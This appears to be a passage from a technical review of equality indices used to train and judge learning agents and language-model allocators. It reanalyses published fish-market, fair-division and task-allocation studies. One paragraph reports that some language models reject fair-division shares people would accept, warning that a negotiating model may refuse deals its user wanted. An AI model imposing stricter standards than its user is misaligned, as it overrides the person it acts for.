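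The paper's worked illustration could also mislead readers about how severe the Atkinson index is. It takes two companies that receive 70% and 90% of what they wanted and raises both figures to the power 10, giving 0.028 and 0.349. It reports an A of 0.889 and an equality score of 0.110, far below the scores of 0.557 for Jain and 0.574 for Gini. The Atkinson value is an arithmetic slip. At ε = 0.5, the formula gives an A of 0.24 and a score of 0.76, so the Atkinson-based score is the highest of the three, not the lowest. (The Jain figure is slightly off too, and should be 0.580.)

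## Why perfect equality is a demanding standard of fairness

Several papers on learning agents treat fairness and perfect equality as the same thing. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) defines an allocation as fair if and only if the Jain index J = 1 or, under its second measure, if and only if the Gini index G = 0. Danassis and colleagues use the Gini condition in their study of agents that compete for resources and in their fish-market study. Both conditions set the zero-inequality benchmark, which an allocation meets only when everyone receives the same amount.

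Researchers rarely apply this standard literally. In the common-signal study, groups of 2 to 64 agents fish from a shared stock, and the average Jain index in the main results ranges from 0.971 to 1.000. Danassis and colleagues call these allocations fair, although an index of 0.971 means a coefficient of variation of 17%. The definition specifies the perfect score but doesn't specify how far below it an allocation can fall and still be fair.

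### What a fair lottery scores

Suppose an allocator distributes 100 identical items among ten agents by drawing a name for each item, with equal chances every time. The process favours nobody, and each agent can expect ten items on average, but some will get more and others fewer.

With T items and N agents, each agent's count has a variance of (T/N)(1 − 1/N), which is 9 here. Dividing by the squared mean, 100, gives the expected CV²:

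expected CV² = (N − 1)/T = 9/100 = 0.09

J is therefore about 1/1.09 = 0.92. Two agents' counts differ by about 3.6 on average, so G is about 0.16, and A is about 0.05 at ε = 1. The lottery produces perfect equality only if all ten agents get exactly ten items, which has a probability of about 1 in 42 million.

| Items drawn for ten agents | Expected CV² | J at that CV² | Average G |
|---|---|---|---|
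| 10 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.991 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.999 | 0.02 |

The process is equally fair in every row, and only the number of draws changes. Danassis and colleagues noticed the same effect when they used their algorithm to schedule meetings. Each participant had many meetings, all drawn from the same distribution, so inequality was low under every algorithm they tried and fell as the number of meetings grew.

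One solution is to compare Jain's index, J, with the values a fair lottery would produce. T × CV², where T is the number of items and CV is the coefficient of variation, is the chi-squared statistic, which is used to test whether counts are consistent with equal chances. For ten agents, a fair lottery produces a value above 16.9 only about 5% of the time. With 100 items, that corresponds to a J below 0.855. A J of 0.92 is therefore consistent with a fair lottery, but a J of 0.80 would be hard to explain by chance.

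The comparison can miss a steady bias in a single round. If an allocator gives five agents 12 items each and the other five 8 each, J is 0.96, which is higher than in a typical lottery. But if the same split repeats for ten rounds, the totals are 120 and 80, and T × CV² is 40, far above 16.9. The test therefore works best on totals over many rounds. It also assumes independent draws, so an allocator that hands out items in batches of ten needs the baseline for 10 draws rather than 100.

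A lottery is also a lenient standard when something better is available. An allocator with 100 identical items could simply give everyone ten.

### Items that cannot be divided

With three items and ten agents, perfect equality is impossible unless the allocator throws the items away. The most equal allocation gives one item each to three agents, for a Jain index of 0.3 and a Gini index of 0.7. At ε = 1, the Atkinson index is 1 for every allocation of the three items. Even with 15 items, the Jain index is at most 0.9.

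An analyst could instead compute the index on each agent's expected number of items. If a lottery gives one item each to three of ten agents, chosen at random, every agent can expect 0.3 items on average, and Jain's index (J) is 1. But J would also be 1 if the lottery gave all three items to one random winner, so equal chances do not rule out a very unequal result.

Taking turns is another option. Danassis and colleagues give an example with three agents and three resources, in which each agent gets one resource per round.

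| | Resource 1 | Resource 2 | Resource 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 0.75 | almost 0 |

The numbers show how much each agent values each resource. Always giving resource 1 to agent 1 and resource 2 to agent 2 leaves agent 3 with almost nothing, and G is 0.33. Under the paper's learning algorithm, agents 1 and 3 each win resource 1 about half the time. The agents then receive average values of (0.5, 1, 0.5), and G falls to 0.17, which is still above 0.

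Reaching G = 0 without discarding anything requires giving resource 2 to agent 3 instead of agent 2 in about 36% of rounds. All three agents then average 0.64, and the total falls from 2 to 1.91. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of electricity grids that call such a loss, as a percentage of the best possible total, the *price of fairness*. Here it is 4.5%. Whether agent 2 should give up so much depends on why the agents' values differ, which the index does not take into account.

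### Envy-freeness, and how people and models judge it

Researchers who study the division of goods often use a different standard, *envy-freeness*, which requires that no agent prefer another's bundle to their own. Suppose one agent wants only apples, another wants only pears, and there are 9 apples and 3 pears. Giving each agent all the fruit they want is envy-free, but J computed on the number of items is 0.8. If the first agent instead gets 3 apples and 3 pears and the second gets 6 apples, J is 1, but each would rather have the other's bundle.

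An audit that also checks for envy-freeness catches this kind of mismatch, but the auditor has to know what the agents want, and agents may misreport it. The check also helps only when the goods and the agents' tastes differ. If everyone wants as much as possible of a single good, only perfectly equal allocations are envy-free, so the check is equivalent to requiring zero inequality.

A relaxed version, *envy-freeness up to one good*, allows envy if removing one item from the other agent's bundle would end it. For identical items, this means no two agents' counts may differ by more than one. Three agents may each receive one item, but no agent may receive two while another gets none. The allocations that meet this standard are therefore the most equal ones possible.

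Han and colleagues compared how people and language models judge such standards. The human answers came from an earlier experiment in which 150 people each judged ten divisions of treasure. In each division, four pirates shared ten items. The participant played one of the pirates and learned how much each item was worth to them. Depending on the version of the experiment, participants said either whether their share was acceptable or whether they wanted to swap with another pirate. The researchers put the same questions to seven language models.

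The models gave the same answer as the matched person between 55% and 67% of the time. People and models ranked the standards in a similar order, with envy-free divisions at the top, but the models distinguished between them much more sharply. People accepted about half of the shares that met only a relaxed standard, whereas the models with the most advanced reasoning accepted almost none. On one set of questions, people accepted 80% of shares when they saw only their own bundle and 86% when they saw everyone's. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, accepted 33% and 19%, respectively.

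People's answers also depended on how the question was worded. They judged 73% of shares acceptable when asked directly, but kept only 31% when offered a swap. Han and colleagues warn that a stricter rule is not safer, because a model that negotiates for someone may reject a division that the person would have accepted. Most participants were from the United States and Canada, and the scenarios left out need and merit. The study also concerns envy rather than equal amounts, so it is only indirect evidence about the zero-inequality benchmark. Still, it suggests that many people are content with divisions that don't meet the strictest standard.

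### When claims are unequal

Suppose four people work 10, 20, 30 and 40 hours on a project that earns 40 units. Equal pay gives them 10 units each and a J of 1, but their pay per hour is 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, which has a J of 0.76. Paying by the hour gives them 4, 8, 12 and 16 units, as in the running example, with a J of 0.83 on pay and 1 on pay per hour. No division can score 1 on both, because the hours differ. Need and prior agreements can conflict with equal pay in the same way.

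Experiments show that many people accept inequality when they think someone has earned it. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that compared the United States and Norway. Researchers paired workers who had completed an online task. One worker in each pair earned $6 and the other nothing. In some pairs a lottery decided who earned the money, and in others the more productive worker did. Members of the public, who had no stake in the result, could then move any amount from one worker to the other.

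The average Gini coefficient that people left in place was about 20 percentage points higher in the United States when productivity decided the winner than when luck did, and about 15 points higher in Norway. In a third version, a lottery chose the winner but half of any money transferred was lost. This cost had no significant effect on inequality in the United States and only a weakly significant one in Norway. The source of the inequality mattered more to people than the cost of removing it.

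The researchers later ran a similar experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025, *Fairness Across the World*). The source of inequality mattered in this experiment too, though more in the mostly rich countries of the OECD than elsewhere.

Almås and colleagues distinguish three views of fairness. Egalitarians equalise workers' payments even when one worker produced more, meritocrats accept inequality from performance but not from luck, and libertarians accept both. The United States and Norway have very similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States has many more libertarians and Norway many more egalitarians. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, had earlier estimated how common three such ideals were among students playing a game in which they chose how much to invest and chance set their rate of return.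 A substantial fraction of the students held each ideal.

The zero-inequality benchmark matches only the egalitarian view in these experiments. But all three views imply equal shares when nobody earned the money, as in many early experiments on fairness. The benchmark is therefore much easier to defend for a windfall than for wages.

### Measuring distance from an unequal norm

The simplest way to allow for unequal claims is to divide each share by the agent's fair share and compute the usual index on the ratios, as when each share is divided by the agent's demand. The method relies on agents claiming honestly. If two agents each ask for 10 units and only 10 are available, proportional division gives them 5 each. If one of them asks for 30 instead, it gets 7.5. J computed on the ratios is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the exaggeration.

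Another approach measures how far the actual allocation is from a *norm*, a list of what each agent ought to receive. Frank Cowell proposed such measures in 1985 to quantify change between two distributions. Hufe, Kanbur and Peichl (2018), in *Measuring Unfair Inequality*, build on his work by constructing a fair distribution from the observed one and then measuring the distance between the two.

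Both the Gini coefficient and the Atkinson index can be adapted to norms other than equal shares. In the Gini formula, the analyst replaces each share in the numerator with the actual share minus the fair share, and keeps the actual total in the denominator. For the Atkinson index at ε = 1, the analyst divides each actual share by the fair share, takes the geometric mean of these ratios weighted by the fair shares, and subtracts it from 1. If the norm is equal shares, these formulas give the ordinary G and A. The table uses the norm (4, 8, 12, 16), which is pay by the hour in the example.

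| Actual allocation | Ordinary G | G relative to the norm | A relative to the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 8, 12, 16) | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| (10, 10, 10, 10) | 0 | 0.250 | 0.101 |
| (1, 8, 15, 16) | 0.325 | 0.113 | 0.069 |
| (4, 8, 15, 13) | 0.238 | 0.113 | 0.016 |

In each of the last two rows, the third worker gets 3 units too many at the expense of a colleague. The adapted Gini coefficient is the same whichever colleague loses the units, but the adapted Atkinson index is over four times as high when it is the worker who was due only 4, since that worker loses 75% of their pay. An analyst who has chosen a norm must therefore still decide how to measure departures from it.

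The choice of fairness norm can change the conclusion drawn from real data. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2011) introduced an "unfairness Gini" in *Measuring unfair (in)equality* and applied it to incomes in Norway from 1986 to 2005. The ordinary Gini coefficient for pre-tax income fell over this period, but the unfairness Gini rose. They attribute the difference to two trends. Incomes became more concentrated at the top, which raised both measures. Women also worked longer hours and gained more education, which more than offset that rise in the ordinary Gini but had less effect on the unfairness Gini.

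Building a norm requires many choices. Hufe and colleagues use one that combines freedom from poverty with equality of opportunity, the idea that circumstances such as sex, race or parents' income should not affect how people fare. As VoxEU's *Measuring unfair inequality* explains, the norm first removes poverty, then scales incomes above the poverty line up or down so that groups with different circumstances have the same mean, while total income stays the same.

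Hufe and colleagues include poverty in their measure of unfairness because responsibility is not all that matters. In their thought experiment, someone serving at a soup kitchen learns that the next person in line is poor through lack of effort, and few people in that position would withhold the soup. In data from 31 European countries, including poverty doubled measured unfairness on average.

A norm also requires information that may be missing. If researchers cannot observe a circumstance, such as the quality of someone's school, they may treat its effects as the result of effort and so underestimate unfairness. Hufe and colleagues note that this bias has led to doubts about whether such estimates are useful.

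Choosing a fairness norm is also hard in engineering. de Carvalho and colleagues find that studies of electricity grids most often use equal treatment, but some share burdens in proportion to each household's capacity and others reward households for their contribution. Some of the studies that reward contribution use the Shapley value as the ideal payment. It pays each member of a group the average amount they add to the group over all possible orders of joining. One index is the root mean square difference between actual and ideal payments, so accepting its result as a measure of fairness depends on accepting that the Shapley value is fair.

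### Levelling down

The allocation (1, 1, 1, 1) has a perfect score on all three indices. The allocation (2, 3, 3, 4) does not, although everyone is better off under it. Its Jain index is 0.947, its Gini index is 0.125 and its Atkinson index is 0.029 at ε = 1. If fairness means zero inequality, an allocator can make the second allocation fairer by taking something from everyone until it matches the first.

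The *levelling-down objection*, which Derek Parfit named, is that if equality is valuable in itself, then making the better-off worse off is an improvement in at least one respect, even when it helps nobody. Some egalitarians accept this but reply that the change is still worse overall, because equality is only one of the things that matter. Parfit described an alternative, now called *prioritarianism*, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how others are doing. Chen and Hooker note that philosophers' views range from belief in a basic duty to pursue equality to the view that inequality is unfair only when it reduces total welfare.

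In the common-signal study, 64 agents sharing a fairly scarce stock of fish exhausted it after an average of 53 of the 500 time-steps. Their combined earnings were 101 and J was 0.99999. When they could observe a repeating signal, comparable to the day of the week, the stock lasted all 500 steps and combined earnings were 1,517. J was slightly lower, at 0.99912, so this outcome was less fair than the collapse when measured by the Jain index alone.

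Reporting total or average earnings alongside the index shows the loss but does not determine which allocation is better. Ogryczak (2005), in *Multicriteria Models for Fair Resource Allocation*, compares the allocations (0, 0) and (2, 8). Because (2, 8) has a higher mean but also more inequality, a planner who maximises the mean and minimises inequality as separate goals has no grounds for rejecting (0, 0).

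The usual reply is to judge allocations by an equally distributed equivalent, which is the mean multiplied by either 1 − G or 1 − A, where G is the Gini index and A is the Atkinson index.

| Allocation | J | Mean | Mean × (1 − G) | Mean × (1 − A), ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 3, 3, 4) | 0.947 | 3 | 2.63 | 2.91 |
| (1, 1, 1, 100) | 0.265 | 25.75 | 7.19 | 3.16 |

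Neither product can fall when one agent gains and nobody loses, but some other combinations of the mean and inequality can. Ogryczak proves that the mean minus half the average gap between agents, which equals mean × (1 − G), never falls after such a gain, but that the mean minus the standard deviation may. For example, moving from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 4) lowers the mean minus the standard deviation from 0 to −0.73.

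Multiplying the mean by J can fail too. If nine agents have 1 unit each and a tenth has 9, the product is 0.648. Giving the tenth agent another unit lowers the product to 0.629. In general, the product falls when an agent who already has more than 1.5 times the fair allocation mark receives a small gain.

The reply has a drawback. In the last row of the table, both products rate (1, 1, 1, 100) above (2, 3, 3, 4), even though three of the four agents have less in the first allocation. Prioritarians can accept some trade-offs of this kind, and a higher ε would reverse the Atkinson ranking. Someone who objects to inequality because it lets one agent dominate the others would reject the ranking at any ε that produces it. The products also depend on the unit of measurement, so, unlike the indices, they cannot be used to compare an allocation of tasks with an allocation of money.

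### The case for keeping the strict benchmark

Despite these problems, the zero-inequality benchmark has the advantage of needing no theory of who deserves what. Egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians can compute the same G from the same amounts even if they disagree about whether it should be lower, but they could not agree so easily on a norm. Almås and colleagues also report evidence consistent with a self-serving bias in people's beliefs about the sources of inequality, which is a reason for caution when those who benefit from an allocation propose the norm for judging it.

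The benchmark is also relatively hard to manipulate. Agents cannot improve the score by exaggerating their needs or misreporting their tastes, because neither enters the calculation. A company that runs an allocator can get a perfect score on any norm-based index by declaring the actual shares fair, unless the norm is fixed at equality. It can still influence the result by choosing what to measure, whom to include and what period to cover.

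Records of merit need particular care when the allocator learns from the results of its own allocations. An agent that gets more tasks early on, perhaps by luck, has more chances to build a good record. If the allocator then gives more tasks to agents with better records, the resulting inequality will look deserved under a norm based on past performance, but it will still show up in an index that compares shares with equality.

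A reasonable compromise is to treat zero inequality as a reference point, so that a departure from it should be explained but does not by itself prove unfairness. Publishing the ordinary index next to the norm-based one shows how much the result depends on the norm. For the four workers paid (4, 8, 12, 16), G is 0.25 relative to equal shares and 0 relative to pay by the hour, so calling their pay fair depends entirely on the claim that hours worked should determine it.

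## How the indices are used to train and judge learning agents

Researchers can use an inequality index to train or judge a learning agent in three ways. They can include it in the reward, which gives the agent an incentive to share more evenly while it trains. They can set it as a constraint, which rules out any policy that misses a chosen level, however well it performs otherwise. Or they can compute it only after training, as a score that does not affect what the agent learns.

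*α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) describes constraints as easy to interpret but often specific to one application. Xu and colleagues object that many fairness rewards depend on the past. For example, an agent that earns a bonus for raising the Jain index of everyone's running totals can take the same action in the same situation twice and earn different rewards, because the totals have changed in between. Standard training methods assume this does not happen. Adding the totals to what the agent observes would solve the problem.

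Kumar and Yeoh avoid retraining. Their agents have already learned how much long-term reward each action is likely to bring, and a central allocator adjusts these estimates for fairness when it makes a decision. The allocator maximises (1 − β) × total utility + β × fairness, where β is a weight between 0 and 1.

With the Jain index J as the fairness function, a fixed β gives equality less influence over each decision as the agents' totals grow, because J depends only on the proportions between those totals. Suppose four agents have accumulated (4, 8, 12, 16), and the next item is worth 2 units to the poorest agent and 3 to the richest. Giving it to the poorest yields 1 unit less utility but a J of 0.882 instead of 0.790. The allocator chooses the poorest agent if β is above 0.916. Once the totals have grown to (40, 80, 120, 160), the same choice still gives up 1 unit of utility but changes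 J by only 0.010, so β must be above 0.990.

### What each index rewards during training

Many training methods improve a policy in small steps, so what matters is how much a small change in the shares alters the score. If an agent with share x receives slightly more and nobody loses anything, the equality scores rise at these rates per unit:

J: (2J/Σx) × (1 − x/m), where m is the fair allocation mark, Σx²/Σx

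1 − G: ((N + 1 − 2i)/N + G) / Σx, where i is the agent's rank from the bottom

1 − A at ε = 1: (1 − A) × (1/(Nx) − 1/Σx)

The table gives these rates for the poorest of four agents who share 40 units.

| Allocation | J | 1 − G | 1 − A (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9.4, 9.8, 10.2, 10.6) | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| (4, 8, 12, 16) | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| (0.1, 9.3, 13.3, 17.3) | 0.035 | 0.027 | 0.947 |

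An agent rewarded with the Jain index has almost no incentive to remove the last small gaps between shares. The derivative of the index with respect to a share x is proportional to 1 − x/m, where m is the sum of the squared shares divided by the sum of the shares. When shares are nearly equal, each one is close to m, so the derivative is close to 0. The derivative of the Atkinson index is also close to 0 in this case.

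The Gini-based score still rewards small improvements near equality, but its rate jumps whenever two agents swap ranks. In the running example, when an agent rises from last place to third, its rate immediately falls by 0.0125. At perfect equality, the rate for each agent is 0.019 just below the others' share and −0.019 just above it. A method that takes fixed-size steps can therefore overshoot and oscillate around the equal allocation.

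If the score is one minus the Atkinson index at ε = 1, the rate at which it rises with an agent's share grows without limit as that share approaches zero. With four agents, cutting a very small share to a sixteenth makes the rate about eight times as high. This gives priority to an agent who has almost nothing, but a small error in estimating that agent's share can then have a large effect on training. If two agents have nothing, giving something to only one of them leaves the score at 0, so the learner gets no reward for that first step.

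Some methods do not use these rates directly. Danassis and colleagues trained the pricing agent for their fish market with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the agent tries out actions and shifts its policy towards those that bring more reward than expected. PPO requires only the value of the reward, but the rates still determine how much the reward differs between a fairly equal outcome and a slightly more equal one. If that difference is very small, random variation between episodes can easily hide it.

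### The fish market with all three indices

Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2021) presented the first version of the fish-market study in *Achieving Diverse Objectives with AI-driven Prices in Deep Reinforcement Learning Multi-agent Markets*. A later version adds a larger market and a test that keeps the agent's prices closer to market levels. The eight harvesters are also learning agents, each trained to increase its own revenue, while the eight classes of buyers follow a fixed rule.

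The researchers compared the pricing agent with market-equilibrium prices, at which buyers spend their whole budgets and harvesters sell their whole catch. They ran every simulation eight times and averaged the last 400 episodes of each run. In the main version, all four goals in the reward have a weight of 1, while other versions train on one goal alone.

The table shows percentage changes from market-equilibrium prices. The last column is the change in J divided by the change in 1 − A, with ε = 1.

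| Training goal | Harvesters' earnings | J | 1 − G | 1 − A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four goals | −7.44 | −0.61 | −2.78 | −0.29 | 2.1 |
| Harvesters' earnings | −1.74 | −0.05 | −0.54 | −0.03 | 1.7 |
| Buyers' satisfaction | −72.91 | −0.64 | −2.86 | −0.29 | 2.2 |
| Fish stocks | −31.37 | −0.72 | −3.08 | −0.33 | 2.2 |
| Fairness | −34.14 | −0.14 | −1.29 | −0.07 | 2.0 |
| All four goals, 10% noise in buyers' valuations | −10.07 | −1.76 | −5.52 | −0.93 | 1.9 |

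The harvesters' earnings become slightly less equal under the pricing agent by all three indices, but the three results are not independent evidence. For small differences between shares, 1 − J is about CV² and A is about CV²/2, so J should change about twice as much as 1 − A. The ratios in the table are close to 2 with one exception, 1.7, which is 0.05 divided by 0.03, and rounding in those two figures could easily account for the difference. In the larger market, with 12 harvesters, 12 classes of buyers and six stocks, J fell by 0.45% and 1 − A by 0.21%, a ratio of 2.1.

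The Jain and Atkinson indices also give similar results in the significance tests. For the harvesters, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the prices had no effect) is 0.0037 for the Jain index and 0.0045 for the Atkinson index. For the buyers, the p-values are 0.0000548 and 0.0000550, respectively.

The Gini-based score fell by 2.78%, more than four times as much as J. Small gaps always look larger on the Gini scale, so the bigger drop does not indicate a larger problem. Across all nine published versions of the agent, the three indices rank the harvesters' results in the same order, apart from one tie on the Atkinson index, so using a different index would not change the comparison.

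The index seems to have had little influence as a training signal. The agent trained on the harvesters' earnings produced more equal earnings on all three indices than the agent trained on fairness alone, and it reduced the harvesters' earnings by 1.74% instead of 34.14%. Training on buyers' satisfaction also gave buyers a more equal result than training on fairness. Danassis and colleagues tested each version against the four-goal version or the market prices, not against each other, so these differences could be partly due to chance. They are still what one would expect from an index that barely changes near equality.

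Even with every goal weighted 1, the fish stocks had more influence on the reward than fairness did, because the reward counts them in raw units. An unfished stock settles at about 5.1 units. The most depleted stock was on average 34% below that level under market prices and 28.5% below it under the four-goal agent. That gain of about 0.28 units is more than 40 times the loss of 0.006 in J, so this exchange raised the agent's reward. To give fairness more influence, a designer would have to raise its weight greatly or rescale the index.

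Danassis and colleagues report a J of at least 0.98 for every version and call all the allocations fair, although the percentages imply a J of about 0.97 for the version with the most noise. The agent trained on buyers' satisfaction has nearly the same J as the four-goal agent, even though its harvesters earned about 70% less. J does not reflect that loss because it is scale-invariant.

Some of the remaining inequality may come from how the researchers set up the harvesters. They write that each harvester is twice as skilled with one of the stocks, but their rule matches harvester 1 with stock 1, harvester 2 with stock 2, and so on, so only four of the eight harvesters are specialists. If the simulation follows this rule, everyone fishes at full effort and each stock brings in the same revenue, the specialists earn 25% more than the others. The Jain, Gini-based and Atkinson-based equality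 scores are then 0.988, 0.944 and 0.994. The published scores for the four-goal agent are 0.98, 0.94 and 0.99, which match if the table truncates to two decimals. But skill cannot be the whole explanation, because the harvesters had a Gini-based score of about 0.97 under market prices.

### Why the buyers' scores are so high

For buyers, the four-goal agent has a J of 0.99, a Gini-based score of 0.98 and an Atkinson-based score of 0.99. Danassis and colleagues do not specify whether they computed these scores at each step or on totals, but the high values are clear evidence that they used totals. Every step brings new buyers, with budgets and valuations drawn at random between 0 and 1, so if satisfaction were proportional to budget, J for a single step would average only between 0.75 and 0.8.

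Over an episode of 500 steps, each class of buyers has both rich and poor steps, so the random budgets average out and the totals end up nearly equal under almost any prices. Even if all the fish at each step went to one class chosen at random, the expected CV² of the totals would be 7/500 = 0.014 and J would be about 0.986. The Gini-based score would be about 0.94, which is below the published figure, so the Gini coefficient at least rules out an allocation this extreme.

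The averaging period may be longer than one episode, because random budgets alone would give a Gini-based score of about 0.987 over 500 steps, while the published changes imply a score of at least 0.99 under market prices. Whatever the period, the buyers' scores are weak evidence that the agent treats rich and poor buyers alike at any one moment. An index computed at each step, or on satisfaction per unit of budget, would be a better test. The study's source code is public, so other researchers could run such a test.

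### Language models scored on equality and return

The *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* scores language models by combining the Gini coefficient (G) with return on investment (ROI), which is the number of tasks solved divided by the cost of the recipients' answers. Shi and colleagues ran each model on 63 task sequences and let it see only the three most recent turns of its history. The score for each run is (1 − G) × ROI. They multiplied the two terms so that a model could not score well while neglecting either fairness or efficiency.

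| Allocator | 1 − G | ROI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: highest returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (1st of 20 models) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 (5th) | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High (20th) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Two simple rules beat all 20 models, and random choice beats 15 of them. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models strongly favour efficiency over equality. Every model distributed work less equally than random choice, with scores from 0.415 to 0.637. However, no model had an ROI above 70, while the rule that favours recipients with high returns reached 122. The models concentrated the work without getting most of the benefit, which may reflect poor judgement about the recipients as much as a preference for efficiency.

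The allocations also depended on the prompt. Limiting the length of the models' output made the allocations less equal, while threats and temptations in the prompt could make them more equal and less efficient. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems.

Replacing the Gini coefficient with another index could change the ranking considerably. If six of the 12 recipients share all the tasks equally, both 1 − G and J are 0.5. If one recipient gets 58% of the tasks and the other 11 share the rest equally, 1 − G is still 0.5, but J is 0.23. Under J, a model that favours one recipient this heavily would therefore score about half as much as a model with the same return that gives half the recipients nothing. With the Atkinson index at ε = 1, a run would score 0 if any recipient received no tasks, whatever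 the return.

Recomputing the ranking with J or A requires the number of tasks each recipient got in each run, which the published averages don't provide. The ranking also depends on how the researchers combine the runs. Shi and colleagues multiply 1 − G by ROI within each run and then average the products. Averaging 1 − G and ROI across runs first and then multiplying the averages would move Claude-Sonnet-4 from fifth place to first, with 33.8 against 32.0 for DeepSeek-V3-0324.

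Some rankings depend less on how equality and ROI are combined. GPT-5-High produced the least equal allocations of the 20 models and had the second-lowest ROI, so it would stay near the bottom under most combinations. The rule that picks the recipient with the fewest tasks beats random choice on both measures, so it would rank higher than random choice under any reasonable combination.

### Training on welfare and judging by the Gini coefficient

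Xu and colleagues train a group of agents on the α-fair welfare function, which underlies the Atkinson index, with α in place of ε. The function is applied to each agent's expected total reward, and all the agents learn to increase the sum of the results.

To choose an action, the method calculates how much better or worse each option is for each agent than what the group would normally do. It then divides each agent's gain or loss by (V + ν)^α, where V is the agent's expected total reward and ν is a small constant, set to 0.1 in the experiments. This gives more weight to agents with low expected rewards. An agent with an expected reward of 0 gets about 10 times as much weight as one with an expected reward of 10 at α = 0.5, 101 times as much at α = 1, and 1,015 times as much at α = 1.5.

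These weights help explain why performance often fell sharply when Xu and colleagues set α above 1. Training then depended almost entirely on the worst-performing agent, and if that agent explored badly, the updates became erratic. This reflects the Atkinson index's steep response to tiny shares, which ν keeps finite. Smaller training steps partly solved the problem.

The experiments use two simulated worlds in which agents collect apples for 500 steps. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so agents that pick too many destroy the supply. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river, and cleaning earns no reward. Xu and colleagues tested two versions of their method at α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5. They compared both with the same algorithms trained on total reward alone and with an earlier method trained on the sum of logarithms, which corresponds to α = 1. They measured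 the total apples eaten and the Gini coefficient.

In Harvest, the fair versions appeared to collect slightly more apples than the versions trained on total reward, and to share them more equally. A higher α usually meant a lower G, except in one version at α = 1.5. In Cleanup, a higher α again led to more equal results, but the gain in apples was minimal and the earlier method seemed to do better.

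The evidence for these differences is modest. Xu and colleagues plot the results as curves, with shaded bands marking the highest and lowest values within 100 consecutive points of training. The bands do not show how much results vary between independent runs, so a small gap between two curves could be due to chance.

The choice of index matters here because the training goal differs from the score. Xu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised form of their method, no update lowers the welfare function, but this guarantee does not cover G. If the agents' totals go from (4, 8, 12, 16) to (4, 8, 12, 20), welfare rises for every α, but G also rises, from 0.25 to 0.295. The Atkinson index with ε equal to α would match the training goal more closely.

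If one agent in Cleanup spends a whole episode cleaning and eats no apples, the Atkinson index is 1 at α = 1 or above, even if the cleaning made the others' apples possible and they share them equally. The Gini coefficient, G, would rise much less. The published curves show the group's total and G, but not how many apples each agent ate, so readers cannot calculate the Atkinson index from them. Readers can estimate the mean multiplied by 1 − G, which is a fairer basis for comparing methods that produce different numbers of apples.

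### Limits on J and G in token scheduling

Du and colleagues aim to maximise the sum of each agent's quota multiplied by its contribution. They drop their limits on the Jain and Gini indices of quota per contribution before solving the problem, because they say the limits make it non-convex and therefore hard to solve.

A set of allocations is *convex* if every mixture of two allocations in the set is also in it, which makes the best one much easier to find. When the contributions are fixed, both limits allow a convex set of allocations. A minimum J sets a maximum angle between the allocation and the diagonal of equal shares, so the allowed allocations form a cone, and a mixture of two points in a cone stays inside it. A maximum G limits a sum of gaps to a fixed multiple of the total, and any mixture of two allocations that meet this limit also meets it. A maximum Atkinson index also allows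 a convex set. Du and colleagues could therefore have kept both limits in this step and solved the problem with standard software, though perhaps not fast enough for real-time scheduling.

Without the limits, the scheduler's formula does not maximise the stated goal. If three agents have contributed 1, 2 and 3 units, and 6 units of quota are shared with a maximum of 4 per agent, proportional shares are (1, 2, 3). Multiplying each agent's share by its contribution and adding the results gives 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. Serving the largest contributor first gives shares of (0, 2, 4) and a higher total of 16, but J for quota per contribution falls from 1 to 0.65. By choosing proportional shares, Du and colleagues restored much of the fairness they had lost by removing the limits.

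The caps prevent quota from being perfectly proportional to contribution. In the default simulation, each of the 500 agents can hold at most 4 units, twice the average share, so an agent reaches the cap when its contribution is twice the average. Contributions follow a very uneven distribution, in which about 16% of agents exceed that level. If every agent starts with no quota left over, the Jain index of quota per contribution should be about 0.97 and the Gini index about 0.05. Neither a minimum Jain index of 0.9 nor a maximum Gini index of 0.1 would then have any effect.

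However, the formula does not reallocate what the capped agents cannot take, so on the same assumptions about 26% of the quota goes unused in each round. None of the three indices would reflect this, because they are scale-invariant. Max-min allocation would allocate the whole quota, but it scores badly on quota per contribution because agents who contributed almost nothing have very large ratios.

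Du and colleagues publish their fairness results only as graphs, for different numbers of agents and different degrees of inequality in contributions. The formula is easy to simulate, so readers can test other indices without the original data. Switching from J to the Atkinson index is unlikely to change which method ranks first on quota per contribution, because the scheduler is designed to equalise that ratio, though including the unused quota in the comparison could change it.

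### Searching for unequal episodes

Average scores can hide occasional episodes in which one agent gets far less than the others. *FairTest* (2026) looks for such episodes in groups of three trained agents. It starts with random episodes and keeps the most promising ones. It then creates new episodes by changing the agents' positions and speeds partway through, or by joining the first half of one episode to the second half of another.

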